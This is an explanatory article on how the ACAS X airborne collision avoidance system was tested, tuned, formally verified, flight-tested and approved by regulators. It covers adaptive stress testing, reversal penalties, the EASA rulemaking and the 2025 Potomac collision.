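A simulator can misrepresent real traffic, so analysts repeat their tests with encounters from other sources. Lee and colleagues report a 2018 comparison between TCAS and a later version of ACAS Xa, the variant for general use. ACAS Xa reduced the probability of an NMAC by about 20 per cent in six million encounters from the US encounter model and by 17 per cent in 75 million from a second set. In a third set of 100,000 encounters, where NMACs were about a hundred times as common, it reduced the probability by 54 per cent. If all encounters counted equally, each figure is based on more than 1,000 NMACs, so chance cannot explain the gap between 20 and 54 per cent. The size of ACAS Xa's advantage therefore depended on the encounters used.

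Testing the logic with a new encounter model cannot reveal errors in assumptions that all the simulations share. One standard assumption is that pilots obey every advisory, responding to the first after five seconds and to later ones after three. If real crews respond more slowly or follow a controller's instructions instead, as one crew did over Überlingen, the results can be too favourable for every set of encounters.

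### Searching for the likeliest failures

Random simulation is good for measuring rates but slow at finding rare failures. The team of Lee and colleagues developed adaptive stress testing, which searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure, and used it on ACAS X prototypes from the FAA. A search algorithm controls everything random in the simulator. In these tests, that was how the pilots chose to fly when not following an advisory. The algorithm receives the following rewards:

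- log p(x | s) at each step, where p(x | s) is the probability of the chosen event x in situation s
- a fixed bonus if the encounter ends in an NMAC
- −d if it ends without one, where d is the smallest distance between the aircraft.

Adding the logarithms of the probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose one path to an NMAC consists of three events with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and another consists of three events with probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.5. The first path has a probability of 0.01 and the second 0.0025, so the algorithm scores the first higher. The penalty −d shrinks as the algorithm gets closer to an NMAC, which helps guide its search.

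Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores high-reward branches of a tree of possible choices most often but sometimes tries neglected ones. The prototype was a compiled program whose internal state they could not read or reset, so the algorithm chose seeds for the random number generator instead of the events themselves. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, so engineers can replay any failure.

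The search found an NMAC in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found none. Several of the failures occurred because the aircraft crossed in altitude after ACAS X had issued its advisory but before the pilots responded, so one pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft. In the example Lee and colleagues describe, ACAS X then reversed the advisory, but the pilot responded too late.

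Other failures involved fast turns, pilots who first manoeuvred against the advisory, or an aircraft that suddenly climbed or descended towards another as they were about to pass. Designers could make ACAS X intervene earlier to guard against such sudden manoeuvres, but it would alert more often. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely the failure is, so the search looks for likely failures.

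With three aircraft, the search found NMACs in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of these, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and ACAS X gave all three the same target climb rate, so they converged without gaining any vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem, and the ACAS X and TCAS teams were both working on it.

Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and rewarded the algorithm for finding encounters in which only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 paths on which only ACAS X had an NMAC, coming from 10 of the positions, and 39 on which only TCAS did, coming from 22. Some of the ACAS X failures involved aircraft climbing or descending at more than 70 ft per second, where its later alerts left too little time. ACAS X also avoids many unnecessary alerts by alerting late, so these failures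 result partly from the trade-off its designers chose.

These counts depend on the starting positions and on how long the algorithm searches, so they are not failure rates. A search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists. The simulations also assumed perfect sensors and left out traffic alerts, which might have prevented some of the sudden manoeuvres.

### Proving that an advisory is safe

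Formal verification can rule out failure in every situation its assumptions allow. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, report that the ACAS X table has about 29 million regions between its grid points, which lead to at least half a trillion cases, so checking the whole table directly is impractical. They instead work out a safe region for each advisory, which contains the situations where following it can prevent an NMAC.

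A simplified example shows how such a region arises. Two aircraft approach head-on at the same altitude. One stays level, and the other receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 ft per minute, or 25 ft per second. Under ACAS X, the pilot is expected to accelerate upwards at a quarter of gravity or more. At a quarter of gravity, the aircraft takes 3.1 seconds to reach the target speed and gains 39 ft. Climbing the remaining 61 ft to the edge of the NMAC zone takes another 2.4 seconds. If the pilot takes five seconds to respond, the advisory must come at least 10.6 seconds before the aircraft are within 500 ft horizontally.

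Earlier proofs assumed that the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed. Cleaveland and colleagues treat the encounter as a game in which the other pilot may manoeuvre independently, even in ways that make a collision more likely. The pilot following ACAS X must choose an acceleration without knowing what the other pilot will choose next. Cleaveland and colleagues used a theorem prover to prove that the pilot following ACAS X always has a manoeuvre that avoids an NMAC if the conditions for the safe region hold.

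The proof requires limits on how sharply each aircraft can manoeuvre, because no strategy can guarantee an escape from a more agile aircraft. It also uses exact positions and speeds, which ACAS X has to estimate. Most importantly, it does not show that ACAS X always picks an advisory whose safe region contains the current situation, so engineers have to check that separately. Cleaveland and colleagues left quantities such as the pilot's acceleration as symbols, so engineers can adapt the proofs to later versions of the table.

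When the logic is a neural network, engineers can verify individual properties of it. Katz and colleagues give the example of checking that a network never orders a descent when both aircraft are flying level and the other one is below. Verifying such a property doesn't measure how often the network alerts, so engineers still need the metrics.

### Fifteen months of tuning ACAS X

The developers of ACAS X used test results throughout the tuning. In the process that Holland and colleagues describe, each round began with a new logic table. Analysts simulated it and TCAS in the same encounters, aiming for ACAS X to match or beat TCAS on every metric. They listed where ACAS X fell short, ranked the problems and passed them to the tuning team. The team worked out which penalties were responsible and changed them by hand or with an optimiser. If no existing penalty could express the desired change,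 they added one. The developers completed nine rounds in fifteen months.

Reversals were one reason the developers needed more than one round. The first version issued nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS. In one encounter it reversed its advisory ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The developers raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for a second one infinite, so the logic could no longer trade a second reversal against other goals. They also inspected many reversals individually and accepted a reversal only if the other aircraft had manoeuvred after the first advisory and created a new danger. Otherwise, ACAS X should have chosen a better first advisory.

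Many of the reversals followed an order to cross the other aircraft's altitude, so the two problems were connected. The table compares three versions of ACAS X with TCAS. Its last column comes from the 2018 comparison that Lee and colleagues report. Holland and colleagues give two figures for alerts and two for reversals, without explaining why they differ.

| Metric | First version | Ninth version, 2013 | Later version, 2018 |
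|---|---|---|---|
| NMAC risk in the US encounter model | Lower | 59% lower | 20% lower |
| Alerts | Fewer | 50% or 59% fewer | 52% fewer |
| Orders to climb or descend | More | 28% fewer | |
| Reversals | Nearly five times as many | 65% or 68% fewer | 46% fewer |
| Altitude crossings | 54% more | 53% fewer | 50.5% fewer |
| Strengthened advisories | | 6% more | |

The ninth version did not quite meet the aim of matching TCAS on every metric, because it strengthened advisories 6 per cent more often. The developers accepted this because ACAS X starts with the mildest advisory that should be safe and strengthens it if necessary, whereas TCAS often starts with a strong one and weakens it later. In the recorded encounters, TCAS weakened a climb or descent to "level off" more than 9,200 times, compared with 14 times for ACAS X. Under a rigid rule, the developers would have had to reject the ninth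 version for a side effect of an improvement they wanted.

The analysts also looked for problems that might not show up in the totals. They examined hundreds of encounters by hand and tested the logic in a cockpit simulator. They plotted where alerts occurred around New York and found 60 per cent fewer alerts than with TCAS and no new clusters. In 13 other terminal areas, the reduction ranged from 43 to 67 per cent.

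The 2018 figures are less favourable, especially for safety and reversals. Selection bias could explain some of the difference, since the developers had revised the logic repeatedly after seeing its results on recorded encounters. But the software had also changed, and the two evaluations may have used different assumptions, such as how many of the other aircraft carried a collision avoidance system. The published figures do not separate these causes. The reductions in alerts and crossings are better supported than the others because they were similar in both evaluations.

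### What flight tests can find

Katz and colleagues explain that the developers ran two major flight tests of ACAS Xa, with 279 scripted encounters in total. The developers could fly only encounters in which the aircraft always stayed safely apart. The tests revealed several performance problems, showed how pilots reacted to the alerts and provided data for correcting the simulators.

Such tests cannot measure the NMAC rate. Even if the 279 encounters had been a random sample of dangerous traffic and none had ended in an NMAC, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The tests are useful for finding errors in the simulator, which the team can correct before simulating millions of encounters.

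ACAS Xa then underwent a nine-month operational evaluation, flying across the United States in unscripted traffic. Despite the earlier tuning and flight tests, the evaluation led to changes in the traffic alert logic and in the software that tracks other aircraft. An evaluation with real crews can also test how pilots respond to traffic alerts, which Lepird's simulations left out. A similar trial of TCAS had also led to changes, including raising the altitude below which the system stops issuing certain alerts.

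### How committees and regulators accept a trade-off

Standards committees judge a collision avoidance system by its results, whatever tuning objective the developers used. For ACAS X, the committees belonged to RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe. Their members include regulators, manufacturers, aircraft operators, and unions of pilots and controllers. The design team regularly presented its safety and alerting metrics, other groups evaluated the system independently, and the committees discussed the results until they reached consensus. RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018.

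The resulting standard includes the logic, as computer code and tables, along with the required performance and tests, so manufacturers do not choose their own balance between NMACs and alerts. The FAA and its European counterpart then issue technical orders for the equipment and approve its installation on each type of aircraft. They also set procedures that the logic relies on. Pilots must give an advisory priority over a controller's instructions, and controllers must stop giving separation instructions to an aircraft once they know it is following an advisory. These procedures address the conflicting instructions that led to the Überlingen collision, a problem that tuning the logic could not remove on its own.

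European approval took several more years. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began work on the necessary rule in December 2019 and opened a public consultation in May 2023 (EASA, 2023). In 2024, EASA proposed allowing aircraft to carry either the current TCAS logic or ACAS Xa. The existing requirement, as summarised on EUR-Lex, covers turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kg or carry more than 19 passengers.

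A draft regulation from EASA describes ACAS Xa as the only variant shown to be equivalent to TCAS in European airspace. Equivalence is a lower standard than the large improvements reported in the United States, but it is suitable for permitting a choice between two systems. Some of those improvements may be smaller in Europe, because Holland and colleagues say that visual passes with 500 ft of vertical separation, which caused the most alerts in the US recordings, are rare outside the United States.

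### Monitoring and the position in 2026

Both TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a message whenever they issue an advisory. Researchers, operators and regulators combine these messages with surveillance data on nearby aircraft to find unnecessary or confusing alerts. They can then change the logic, the airspace procedures or pilot training. Developers also used encounters recorded from TCAS messages to tune its successor, ACAS X.

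Monitoring provides much better evidence about alerts than about collisions. If a system fails to issue an advisory, it broadcasts no message, and the failure may come to light only through an incident report. Collisions are too rare to confirm an improvement. At today's 75 million jet flight hours a year and one collision per 650 million hours, about six would occur in 50 years. Halving the rate would reduce that to about three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

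In January 2026, FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance* reported that US and European regulators had acted to permit ACAS X in commercial airspace. It did not give the number of equipped aircraft or alert rates from service. The evidence for ACAS X therefore still comes mainly from simulations and flights before deployment.

The collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter over the Potomac River in January 2025, which killed 67 people, has increased interest in the system. At low altitude, however, collision avoidance systems stop advising pilots to manoeuvre, and tuning the penalties would not have changed that. The airliner's TCAS worked as designed but gave no such advisory. Neal Suchy, who manages the FAA's collision avoidance programme, told investigators that ACAS Xa would also have issued only a traffic alert. To get an advisory, designers would have had to lower the altitude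 limit, and they would have to weigh that change against the risks of sudden manoeuvres close to the ground.

Suchy also presented a simulation of the accident with a prototype of ACAS Xr, the variant for helicopters, on board the Army aircraft. Its crew would have received a traffic alert 73 seconds before the collision. This is encouraging, but replaying one accident cannot show how often the prototype would alert unnecessarily on busy helicopter routes. AVweb's *NTSB* reported that the US National Transportation Safety Board, after its investigation, called for collision avoidance systems to be improved and more widely used. UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington* (2026) reported that in November 2026 a National Academies committee urged faster development of standards and certification for helicopter systems, followed by a requirement to install them.

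Developers are also still testing ACAS X on uncrewed aircraft. AVweb's *Reliable Robotics Completes Detect-And-Avoid Flight Testing* describes scripted encounters around a California airport to examine how the system's behaviour changes between cruising flight and the traffic near an airport. Reliable Robotics passed the data to two RTCA committees, which will use it to help write the next standards.
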